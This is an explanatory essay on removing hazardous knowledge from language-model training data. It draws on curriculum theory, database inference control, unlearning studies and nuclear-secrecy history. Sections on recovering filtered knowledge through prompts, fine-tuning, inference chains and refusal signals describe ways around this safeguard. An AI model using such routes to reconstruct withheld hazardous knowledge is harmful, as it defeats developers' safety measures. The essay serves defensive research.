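# Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training data: the null curriculum comparison and what models can still infer

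## The null curriculum and what corresponds to it in model training

The American education scholar Elliot Eisner coined the term null curriculum in 1979 for what a school does not teach, whether by choice or by neglect. Educators use it when they ask how these gaps affect pupils. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also remove some documents from the training text before training begins, which developers call data filtering. Some filtering only removes junk, but some targets hazardous subjects, on the reasoning that a model trained without material on a subject will be little help to someone who wants to use that subject to do harm.

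Anyone planning a removal of that kind needs to know how much a learner loses when a subject is left out, and how much of that subject the learner can work out from what remains. Educators have argued about the first question for more than forty years, and they have carefully measured that loss at least once.

### Eisner's three curricula

Eisner taught art in Chicago's public schools before he became a professor at Stanford. He wrote *The Educational Imagination* partly to oppose educational trends of the 1970s, especially narrowly specified teaching objectives and standardised tests. In a reflection from 2000, reprinted on the Museum of Education's page for the book, he complained that language and number still dominated people's idea of intelligence. That concern probably helps explain his interest in what schools leave out.

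His book describes three curricula that every school has. The explicit curriculum is what the school writes into syllabuses and lesson plans and then teaches. The implicit curriculum, which many educators call "hidden", is what pupils pick up from how the school works, such as who gets rewarded, which texts count and how teachers treat pupils. In ASCD's *Reimagining the Null Curriculum* (2017), H. Richard Milner gives the example of children absorbing the idea that boys are stronger than girls. The null curriculum is whatever pupils get no opportunity to learn.

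*Revisiting the Functions of Curriculum Theory* (Cahapay, 2020) classifies curricula by whether material is taught and whether it is learned. The explicit curriculum is both taught and learned, the hidden curriculum is learned without being taught, and the null curriculum is neither taught nor learned. This definition of the null curriculum is too strong, because a child whose school never mentions evolution may still read about it at home. Most of the difficulty with language models is similar, since leaving knowledge out of the training data does not guarantee that a model lacks it.

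Eisner thought a curriculum could leave out both subject matter and ways of thinking, or "intellectual processes". In a 1990 article, *Who Decides What Schools Teach?*, he named anthropology, law, child development and political science among the subjects that had never become standard in American schools. Cahapay reports that Eisner's intellectual processes included feeling and bodily skill as well as cognition. Milner gives an example of the second kind of omission, in which a class reads plenty of books that contain sexist language but never practises questioning it.

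Eisner's main claim was that such gaps have consequences, because ignorance narrows the options a person can consider and the angles from which a person can see a problem. Lebeaume's *Curriculum exclu, implicite, explicite* quotes the passage at length. *Sociological Influences of the Four Curricula* (Delgado and Mark, 2021) reproduces his phrase for what pupils miss: "the perspectives they may never know about, much less be able to use". He also thought that pupils who notice an omission, as when schools teach wars and not peace, may conclude that the missing subject does not matter much. The gap can be as large as Darwin's theory, one of Delgado and Mark's examples, or as small as a lesson on the New Deal that never mentions its failure to end unemployment.

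In 1990, Eisner attributed the gaps to tradition, textbooks that publishers design to avoid alienating anyone, and standardised tests that make it risky for teachers to stray. His account involves no deliberate decision to keep teenagers from learning law. When the American Anthropological Association wrote a course for secondary schools in the 1960s, it had to disguise the course as social studies.

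### An objection from 1986, and how a filter meets it

A school leaves out almost everything it could teach, and nobody wants to call all of that a curriculum. Flinders, Noddings and Thornton made this point in a 1986 essay that Cahapay places at the centre of the later dispute. They argued that one can identify a null curriculum only by reference to what somebody judges worth teaching, so two people with different ideas of a good education will find different gaps in the same timetable. They concluded that the concept resists precise definition but is still useful to people who plan and evaluate courses. More than thirty years later, Cahapay found educators still divided between those who use it as a tool of social criticism and those who want to observe it in real schools. Cahapay also found no settled procedure for identifying a given school's null curriculum.

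The builder of a hazard filter avoids most of this difficulty by naming the target in advance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, targets a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. The excluded domain is the subject the developer wants to keep from the model, and the retained domain is everything the model should still learn. Once someone has written down the excluded domain, other people can check whether any document belongs in it and count the filter's mistakes, which a school inspector can't do for "things pupils ought to have heard of".

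The value judgement remains, but it is now made in choosing the target, where people can at least see it and dispute it. One reason to dispute it comes from *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), which argues that filters built for safety work just as well for political suppression and cites Chinese keyword lists for material that violates "core socialist values".

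### What one omission did to American pupils

The effect of leaving a topic out is hard to measure because places that omit it also differ in other ways from places that teach it. A state whose schools skip evolution, for example, probably also has more parents who reject it. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) avoids this problem.

US states publish science standards, which set out what pupils in public schools should know in each grade. Standards are not lessons, but they shape textbooks, exams and local lesson plans, and 88 percent of biology teachers in a national sample reported focusing heavily on them when they teach evolution. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded the coverage of evolution in their standards and 15 reduced it. Two published reviews had scored every state's coverage, and Arold put the scores on a scale from 0 (no evolution, or a creationist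 treatment) to 1 (very comprehensive). The study then compares pupils who started high school shortly before a reform with pupils in the same state who started shortly after it. In simplified form the model is:

outcome = β × (evolution score) + pupil's background + state effect + cohort effect + survey-year effect + error

The number of interest is β, the change in the outcome when the score goes from 0 to 1. The state effect absorbs permanent differences between states such as Kansas and Connecticut, and the cohort effect absorbs national shifts in opinion. The remaining variation comes from the exact timing of the reforms, which depended on accidents such as when a governor came up for election and when school board members' terms ended.

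| Outcome | People in the sample | Effect of going from 0 to 1 | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly in grade 12 | over 15,000 | +5.8 percentage points | +18% |
| Adults who accept that humans developed from earlier animals | over 1,800 | +33.3 percentage points | +57% |
| Adults who work in life sciences | over 6 million | +0.035 percentage points | +23% |

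The reforms had no detectable effect on pupils' knowledge of other scientific topics, on religious belief or on political attitudes. Private schools do not have to follow the standards, and among their pupils the effect on evolution knowledge was close to zero, although the estimate is imprecise. The effects therefore probably came from the teaching of evolution rather than from some general change in the reforming states. The journal version, Arold (2024), reports the same three main results.

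The effect on belief is by far the largest of the three but comes from the smallest sample, so its exact size is somewhat uncertain. All three figures describe a change from no coverage to very comprehensive coverage, which is more than a typical reform. A score of 0 also covers creationist treatment as well as silence, so the study does not isolate the effect of omission. In a summary for general readers in Education Next (2022), Arold argues that states which require thorough teaching of evolution help to grow the scientific workforce. The estimates support this, though the gain is roughly one extra life scientist for every 2,900 adults. Despite these limits, the results support Eisner's claim, because what fourteen-year-olds were or were not taught in biology class still affected their beliefs, and for a few of them their jobs, years later.

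The same study also gives an idea of how much pupils learn about a topic their school leaves out. The average pupil answered 32 percent of the evolution questions correctly, under standards with an average score of 0.65. On Arold's estimate, that pupil would still have answered about 28 percent correctly under standards that scored zero. Some of those answers were presumably guesses, but many children seem to have learned about evolution elsewhere. The estimated effect of the standards on knowledge was larger for pupils without a computer at home, which fits this explanation, though the difference from other pupils could have been due to chance.

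### How a language model learns

A language model is a program with adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty and continues through the text.

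Developers call the average penalty the loss. The training text is the whole collection of documents, and it is very large even for small models. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 5 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens, which they treat as a small experiment that a university can afford. Google's Gemma 2B, an older public model with less than half as many parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

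A model learns facts in pretraining by predicting text. What it can state about volcanoes, for example, comes partly from text about volcanoes and partly from text about other things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) puts this dependence strongly: "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora". This is why filtering the training text is appealing. A developer can also train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge is still in the parameters and a determined user may get it out. The hope with filtering is that the model never acquires the knowledge.

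Most leading developers filter for safety in some form, according to the same paper, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes typical filters as selecting by web address or profanity and removing only a small amount of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists duplicates, pornography and personal data among the material Beam's developers removed, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future. Deliberately removing an entire field of knowledge is more ambitious and probably still rarer.

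Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller body of text. It can use the same next-token prediction as pretraining. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. If they publish the parameters, anyone with suitable computers can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

### School and training text side by side

The comparison between a school and a training text is an analogy, and no paper on data filtering seems to have taken up Eisner's term. Machine-learning researchers use "curriculum learning" for something different, the study of how the order and mixture of training data affect the result. The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to joining the two fields. They took a large collection of educational web pages and kept only what fits the American school curriculum from kindergarten to Grade 5. They trained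 one model, LittleLearner, on the filtered pages and a second model of the same size and type on the unfiltered collection.

| | A pupil | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where knowledge comes from | School, but also family, friends, books and the internet | The training text, until someone adds documents, tools or more training |
| Who causes the gap | Often nobody in particular | For an excluded domain, the developer, on purpose |
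| How anyone can measure it | Wait for a reform and compare neighbouring year groups | Train a second model on unfiltered text and compare |
| What the learner makes of it | May notice the silence and draw conclusions | Has no syllabus to compare with, and may simply make something up |

The first row matters most. Arold's pupils still knew a fair amount under standards that scored zero, but LittleLearner had no source besides its training text. Its accuracy on science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* was much lower for questions beyond Grade 5 than for easier ones, while the unfiltered model did about equally well on both. When asked what Schrödinger's cat is, LittleLearner answered that it is "a cat with two faces". Omission therefore works better on a model than on a child, as long as the training text is all the model has. The advantage shrinks once someone connects the model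 to a search engine.

Models have many gaps caused by neglect, although the second row might suggest otherwise. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes how dialects, rare grammatical forms and minority cultural references drop out of model output because the training text hardly contains them, and warns that the loss may become permanent as developers train new models on the output of old ones. Deliberate filters can accidentally add to these gaps. Stranisci and Hardmeier, in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, built a benchmark of harm filters because so few researchers had studied how the filters affect groups who already face discrimination. Other gaps come from deliberate choices made by someone other than the developer. According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese because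 the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. Gaps like these are null curricula in the old sense, and the 1986 objection fully applies to them because nobody has written down what should have been there.

Eisner's two kinds of omission do not apply equally well to model training. A filter can remove subject matter, but removing a way of thinking is harder because the model meets the same patterns of reasoning in thousands of other subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, which is roughly consistent with this explanation. LittleLearner did lose skills along with facts. On Grade 8 mathematics, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model. But Li and colleagues had removed everything above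 a certain level in all subjects, whereas a hazard filter leaves the rest of science and mathematics in place.

Li and colleagues also warn against treating their model, LittleLearner, as a model of a child, and one of their results shows why. LittleLearner is better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, although children must master single-digit division first. Someone designing a filter therefore can't safely rely on a teacher's sense of what a learner has to know first to judge which knowledge a model needs.

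### Five ways an omitted topic can still reach a model

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* claims that a model cannot output information absent from its pretraining data unless someone later trains the model on it or supplies it as context. This is too strong, because a model may also infer the missing information. A good filter and some control over what users add may therefore not be enough. For example, if a developer wants a model to know nothing about ocean tides and removes every document on the subject that the filter can find, the model can still learn about tides in five ways.

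1. Leakage. The filter misses some of the material. A sailor's memoir contains two pages on spring tides, and the filter classes it as a memoir. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted tokens often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a developer must either throw away good text or let some bad text through. The paper also recalls early language models that showed knowledge which seemed to be missing from their training data, and gives the example of an English sentence that breaks into French halfway. Even LittleLearner's very strict filter was not perfect: a search for 126 phrases from higher grades found matches in 0.09 percent of the passages that it had kept. A better filter reduces leakage. It does nothing about the next three routes.

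2. Transfer. The retained documents cover gravity, orbits and waves, and a model that has learned those subjects will answer tide questions better than one that has not, though it never read a sentence about tides. How far this reaches probably depends on how close the subjects are. When Li and colleagues made LittleLearner bigger, it improved somewhat at Grade 6 and 7 mathematics, which overlaps with the arithmetic in its training text, and hardly at all at Grade 8. To cut transfer off, a developer has to widen the excluded domain, and then the model also loses physics that its users wanted.

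3. Inference from scattered hints. Harbour logs record the hours at which ships could cross a sandbar. Almanacs give the phases of the moon. No document connects the two. If the model nevertheless states, with none of this in the question, that high water keeps time with the moon, it has drawn a conclusion from evidence spread over its training text. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Unlike transfer, it yields a particular fact that a tester can look for. No single logbook gives the fact away, so a filter that judges documents one at a time has no reason to remove any of them.

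4. Reasoning at the time of use. A user asks what the moon's pull would do to an ocean on a spinning planet, and the model works it out step by step in the course of its answer, arriving at two high waters a day. Here the conclusion need not have been in the parameters at all beforehand. The model needs only the premises, which are ordinary retained physics, and enough skill to put them together. A filter that is good enough for a weak reasoner may therefore fail with a strong one, even if the two have the same training text.

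5. Later supply. The user pastes in an encyclopedia article on tides, lets the model search the web, or fine-tunes it on a shelf of oceanography textbooks. No filter can prevent this, though it can make it more expensive. The fine-tuning needed to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one is its recovery cost, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, look for ways to raise it beyond what filtering achieves alone. Handing over the material is also no guarantee that the model can use it. Li and colleagues put three worked solutions for each type of problem in front of LittleLearner and saw no gain above Grade 5, and a round of further training that included harder questions did not close the gap either. They add that a model of 5 billion parameters may be worse at learning from its prompt than the largest ones, so a developer should not count on the same helplessness in a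 bigger model with a good textbook in front of it.

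## Deciding what to leave out when facts follow from other facts

The obvious way to keep a model from learning about ocean tides is to remove documents about tides from its training data. A 2023 proposal on an AI safety forum took roughly this approach to hazardous subjects. Its author wanted developers to keep information that helps people break into computers or cause biological harm out of the training text of their most capable models. The author expected this to be fairly easy. A small language model could learn to recognise the documents, and the filter could miss some of them and still be mostly effective, because models of the time learned little from a small amount of text. The author also expected few developers to object, because the information was narrow and largely separate from what ordinary users want.

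The plan depends heavily on hazardous knowledge being separate from useful knowledge. One reader objected that a model ignorant of attacks would write insecure programs. The author replied that writing safe programs takes quite different knowledge, and that the overlapping part could stay in the training data. Neither had a way to determine where the boundary lies, and it becomes harder to draw when a model can infer facts on one side from facts on the other.

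### Tigers, cats and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing a subject from a model does not stop the model from dealing with it. They write about unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove some piece of knowledge. At best, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the material. A perfect filter produces such a model from the start, so their argument also applies to filtering.

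They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer forbids the concept of a tiger and removes it perfectly. The model still has every part of the tiger's definition, because the definitions of cat and zebra use the same parts. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would lose zebras.

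A user can bring the tiger back by explaining in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and write it roughly as

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model without the forbidden knowledge and X is a set of questions about tigers. With the right prompt, M′ answers about as well as M did without it. It makes no difference whether M′ forgot about tigers or never met one. The paper concludes that developers also have to check what users ask and what the model answers. It doubts that such checks can catch everything, because the same question may be harmless in one context and not in another.

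The paper contains no experiments, and its tiger example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. "Tiger" is only a name for a combination of features. A model that knows about cats, size and stripes can describe a big striped cat, but it can't work out that such animals exist or that they live in Asia. A user who types all of that into the prompt already knew it, so they gain nothing. The worrying case is a user who supplies a little information and gets back a lot more. How often that happens has to be measured with open-book tests rather than argued from definitions.

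### When a fact is really withheld

The inference closure of a set of facts is everything a given learner can derive from them, including the facts themselves. C(F, L) denotes the closure of the retained facts F for the learner L. The developer has withheld a fact *h* from L only if *h* is outside C(F, L). Deleting every sentence that states *h* removes it from F, but *h* may well remain in C(F, L).

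A set of facts is sufficient if the learner can derive *h* from that set alone. The learner can derive *h* as long as one sufficient set remains intact, so the developer has to remove at least one fact from every sufficient set, but can choose which.

Suppose a developer wants a model not to know the height of a lighthouse. The developer has removed every statement of the height, but four other facts relevant to it remain. Removing each one would prevent some number of harmless uses.

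| Fact | Content | Harmless uses lost |
|---|---|---|
| a | A chapter on measuring with angles, including the sun's height in the sky through the year | 40 |
| b | The length of the lighthouse's shadow at noon on midsummer's day | 5 |
| c | A table of the shadow that a one-metre stick casts at noon on each date | 12 |
| d | The angle up to the top of the lighthouse from a buoy at a known distance | 3 |

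A learner can infer the height from {a, b} by geometry, from {b, c} by comparing the lighthouse's shadow with the stick's, or from {a, d} by geometry from the buoy. No single fact belongs to all three sets, so the developer must remove at least two facts to prevent all three inferences.

| Removed | Sufficient sets that survive | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| b | {a, d} | 5 |
| c and d | {a, b} | 15 |
| b and d | none | 8 |
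| a and b | none | 45 |
| a and c | none | 52 |

Removing {b, d} is sufficient and causes the smallest loss, 8. The model keeps the chapter on angles and the table of shadows, and loses two measurements that few people wanted.

The text also contains a fact e, a scale map of the village on which the artist drew the midsummer shadow. The weaker learner got nothing from the drawing, but a stronger learner trained on the same text measures it and recovers b. The sets {a, e} and {c, e} are now sufficient too, and removing {b, d} leaves both intact. The developer could remove the map as well, but if the map has 100 harmless uses, the total loss would be 108. Removing {a, c} instead would lose only 52. The smallest possible loss has therefore risen from 8 to 52, even though the training text hasn't changed.

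The answer that sacrificed less knowledge failed because it assumed the learner would not find another way to derive b. Removing {a, c} works for the derivations on the map, but it would also fail if the learner could rebuild the chapter on angles from more elementary mathematics. A filter's success therefore depends on how well the developer estimates what the learner can derive.

Finding the removal that blocks every deduction with the least loss of information is also computationally hard. Four facts allow sixteen possible removals, which can be checked by hand, but fifty allow more than a quadrillion. Su (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, proved that a database version of this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Missing the best removal is probably the smaller worry, because it only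 discards some extra harmless text, whereas overlooking one set of facts that implies the hazardous one leaves that fact deducible.

### The inference problem in databases

Su's result comes from a field that has worked on this problem since at least the 1980s. A database may hold both secret and ordinary data, and people with a low clearance see only the ordinary part. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues reviewed the research for the US government's National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report 005*. They describe the inference problem as users deducing secret information from data they are allowed to see. The deduction doesn't require breaking through any security mechanism, and it works equally well if the secret was never in the database. A model whose developer removed every document on a subject is in the same situation.

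Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues give an example with salaries in *Minimal Data Upgrading to Prevent Inference and Association Attacks*. If an employee's rank and department together reveal the salary, at least one of them needs a classification as high as the salary's. This is the lighthouse condition for a single sufficient set. A designer can satisfy every such rule by giving everything the highest classification, just as a developer can withhold anything by training on no text.

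Dawson and colleagues therefore look for a minimal classification, in which the designer can't relax any label further without opening a leak. Their algorithm finds one quickly, in time that grows at most with about the square of the problem's size. A minimal classification doesn't always have the lowest cost, though. In the lighthouse example, {a, c} is minimal because putting back either fact reveals the height, but it costs more than six times as much as {b, d}. Stickel (1994), in *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading*, adapted a theorem-proving procedure to search for the lowest total cost. Dawson and colleagues doubt that this is worth the computation, partly because people can reasonably disagree about the costs. People can also disagree about how to count "harmless uses", since somebody has to decide whether a nurse's question counts for as much as a crossword solver's.

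Facts can be inferred without being proved. Ashby and colleagues describe three kinds of channel through which a user can infer a secret. In a deductive channel, the user can prove the secret from the visible data. In an abductive channel, the user can prove it only by assuming something that the data do not contain. In a probabilistic channel, the visible data make the secret more likely than the designer is willing to accept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives an example of how easily these kinds overlap. Unlearning that supposedly removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano may leave in the model the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites also form craters, so these facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but almost anybody would guess it from them. A developer who removes only enough information to block proofs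 will therefore leave enough for many useful guesses.

Many database researchers simplified the problem by assuming a closed world, in which a user reasons only from what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues point out that real adversaries also use common sense and specialist knowledge, and can learn something even from the absence of an entry. The closed-world assumption hardly fits a language model, because its training text covers nearly everything and has no list of columns from which a designer could identify the possible deductions.

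Database designers have another advantage in that they can hide a column from junior staff and still show it to senior staff, while a filter removes a document for every user of the model. Even so, Ashby and colleagues find that protecting data regularly conflicts with letting people do their jobs. One of their examples is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is secret as a whole although no single entry is, like the harbour logs and almanacs in the tides example.

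### Removing a fact together with its supports

Machine-learning researchers have recently tried to apply the condition to trained models. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) define deep unlearning as removing a fact and enough of its supporting facts that nobody can deduce it from what remains. If a model loses the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross but retains the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, the unlearning is only superficial.

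To test this they invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical details and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. A closed world of this kind makes it possible to compute the closure exactly. (It also makes the rules tidier than life. A husband's son may be a stepson.) They fine-tuned four models, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, on the invented facts and then tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. For each attempt they measured two things:

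- recall, the share of a minimal set of facts to remove that the method did remove, using whichever minimal set it came closest to completing
- accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept

Averaged over the targets, no method reached 80 percent on both recall and the share of unrelated facts kept. To remove a fact about one child with 80 percent recall, even the best combination of method and model lost 23 percent of the unrelated facts. Models lost facts about families at a higher rate than facts about birthplaces and jobs, probably because family facts are more similar to the target.

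Part of that damage comes from the unlearning method, which changes neighbouring answers when it pushes a model's parameters away from the targeted ones. A filter doesn't have this side effect, so the 23 percent is not an estimate of the damage filtering would do. The structure of the facts is a better guide to that. Removing a single relationship could require removing more than ten others, and for over half the facts the search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. Even in a world of 700 facts, there are often many ways to withhold one of them, and the choice determines which other facts are lost.

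*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice for larger models. The method starts from a target fact, such as that two characters in the Harry Potter novels are siblings, and searches the model for chains of other facts that lead to the same conclusion. It discards chains that don't actually support the target. Then it picks a minimal set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, and a standard unlearning method removes those facts along with the target. Because the method treats every derivation as a chain of links between two characters, picking the set is a minimum cut problem, which computers can solve quickly.

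They compared three choices of what to remove, for 100 targets in each of two models. The table gives their results with one of five unlearning methods. A supporting-chain score of 0 means the chains are as strong as before, and 1 means every chain has a broken link.

| Model | What they removed | Supporting chains broken | Nearby facts on which the answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.56 | 95% |
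| | Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| | Target and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.39 | 93% |
| | Target and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| | Target and cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

With one method on Qwen, removing the lowest-weight set of facts got most of the benefit and did a small part of the damage. With the other four methods, it avoided less of the damage on Qwen, and on Gemma it left many chains of inference intact. The weights are also rough, because Wang and colleagues base them on the model's confidence in each fact, which may have little to do with how many people use it.

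As the lighthouse example suggests, the method's weakest part is its list of chains. Wang and colleagues searched the models' written answers and found supporting chains for 76 percent of the targets on Gemma and 91 percent on Qwen. When they also read candidate names out of the models' internal calculations, the figures rose to 93 and 96 percent. A reference graph built from the novels showed that every target had such chains. That graph covers family relationships in seven famous books, and nobody has one for a whole science. When they increased the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and they suspect that undiscovered chains are part of the reason.

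### The Nth Country Experiment

Governments faced this question with people long before language models existed. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory gave the job to two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

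They had no experience of weapons work and could use only published literature, though they could run calculations on the laboratory's computers. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty more years of published physics to draw on. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give anything away. This precaution fits the logic of inference closure, since a good learner can derive other facts from a hint that an idea is worth pursuing.

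The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the team took almost three to produce a complete design on paper. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The State Department called the design workable in an announcement.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) reports that two of the laboratory's own reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in their design was unwarranted. The government has blacked out so much of the report that outsiders can't check who was right. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), adds that a paper design is a very small step compared with producing the materials and assembling the device. The experiment seems to show that capable people can reconstruct a large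 part of a secret subject from open sources, but it is weaker evidence that they can know their reconstruction is correct.

### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons, had much less training. In 1979 he wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to a Kirkus review of his later book, he worked from encyclopedia articles, basic college physics books, technical articles, interviews with scientists and officially approved visits to weapons plants. The government went to court to stop publication. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that sizeable parts of the text described the essential design and should be secret.

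The government argued that Morland had printed secrets, but it also claimed the right to classify information compiled from public sources if the result was dangerous enough. It wanted to control part of the closure as well as the facts. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) concluded that the article contained concepts he could not find in public. He added that even where the pieces were public, Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant information and make the right educated guesses.

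The injunction did not last. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how physicists at another national laboratory wrote to a senator, pointing out published sources of the same information. The government classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A newspaper also printed a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret too. The government then gave up, and the magazine published the article in November.

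The attempt at secrecy had probably made matters worse, because anyone could infer from the lawsuit that the article was worth reading. Shumailov and colleagues see a similar risk in models that refuse to answer, since a malicious user can learn from refusals which requests are on the right track. A filtered model reveals less this way, as long as the gaps in its knowledge look like ordinary ones.

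### Derivable in principle and derivable in practice

Both cases also support a reply to Shumailov and colleagues. Nearly everything in science follows from other facts and enough observation, yet people still take decades to find it. A filter can't block every possible derivation, but it may only need to make derivation slow, difficult and unreliable. We can add this to the condition as a limit on effort. The developer has then withheld *h* for practical purposes if L can't derive it from F within the time and resources a misuser would have.

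Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and so get a hydrogen bomb sooner. More than a quarter of a century after the first test, only five countries had one. He also recalled that a French team left an elementary step out of an equation in the late 1930s and that no physicist noticed for about a year. The case for the 2023 proposal rests on delay too. Its author accepted that a model might find the excluded information on the internet or work it out itself, but expected both to come later than other dangers, which would leave more time for safety research. Models that search the web are now common, so at least part of that delay is already over.

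Lack of skill is a less dependable obstacle for models than for people. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done what the Livermore team did, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory selected strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A country can't easily produce more such people, but a developer who trains a better model can run as many copies as its computers allow.

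Some skill never gets into text. Frank told his audiences that even a stolen set of blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that transferring real understanding was much harder. Historians of technology call this tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside others who already have it. The need for industrial capacity is another barrier. As Warren put it, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." These obstacles protect the public whether or not a developer filters anything, so they reduce both the danger from a failed filter and the benefit from a successful one. Both obstacles are probably smaller in fields where a person needs only a computer to act on what a model says.

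Experimental results are the hardest facts to infer once they have been removed. A model can derive a theorem from axioms, but it can't work out the height of a lighthouse from geometry alone. It needs a record of the height or of something closely connected with it, such as a shadow or an angle, or it needs someone to go and take the measurement. Developers can use this when they choose what to remove. In the worked example, the facts that can be removed with little loss, b and d, are both observations of one building, while a and c are general knowledge that many people need. Hazardous subjects may often have the same structure, with a modest number of specific experimental results resting on a large body of ordinary science. Removing those results would then take away little useful knowledge, and they would be hard for a model to recover by reasoning, provided the developer also finds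 the places where someone recorded them in another form, as the artist did on the village map.

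## Removing the material from the training text

Once a developer has decided what to withhold, they have to find it in the training text. There are billions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers usually use a classifier, a program that scores text by how likely it is to belong to the excluded domain. The developer sets a threshold and removes whatever scores above it.

### Whole documents or single tokens

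Most filters classify whole documents, so they have to keep or discard all of the sailor's memoir. A filter that classifies single tokens can cut the memoir's two pages on spring tides and keep the rest. This kind of filter is harder to build because hardly anyone has labelled text token by token. It also leaves gaps in the documents.

Mixed documents are very common. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Only about 23 percent of the educational web pages they trained on contained no medical tokens. In another 40 percent, medical tokens made up no more than a tenth of the document. A document classifier labeled 18 percent of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them would discard as much non-medical text as medical text,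 and it would miss the medical passages in the rest.

There are two ways to filter a token, masking and removal. Masking leaves the token in the model's context, but the training procedure ignores the penalty for failing to predict it. Removal ignores the penalty too, and also replaces the token with a blank placeholder. For example, suppose "spring tide" is filtered from the sentence "The ferry was late because the spring tide had covered the quay." With masking, the model still has those words as context when it predicts "quay", and may learn a little about tides from that. With removal, the context shows only that something had covered the quay. This hides the subject more thoroughly but makes the sentence less coherent.

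### How errors add up

Suppose a training text has 500 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of them, or 500 million, are about tides. A classifier catches 98 percent of the tides text and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else.

- Tides text that stays in: 500 million × 0.02 = 10 million tokens
- Harmless text that goes out: 499.5 billion × 0.01 ≈ 5 billion tokens

Ten million tokens is roughly a hundred books about tides. The filter also discards about ten harmless tokens for every token about tides, because there is so much more harmless text to misclassify. Losing 5 billion tokens, only 1 percent of the total, matters little if they come evenly from all subjects. But if most are about sailing and oceanography, the model could lose much of what it would have learned about both.

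The developer can reduce one error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. The rates in this table are invented, but real classifiers behave similarly.

| Threshold | Tides text caught | Other text wrongly flagged | Tides tokens left | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.05% | 100 million | 0.25 billion |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.2% | 50 million | 1 billion |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1% | 10 million | 5 billion |
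| 0.2 | 99.8% | 10% | 1 million | 50 billion |

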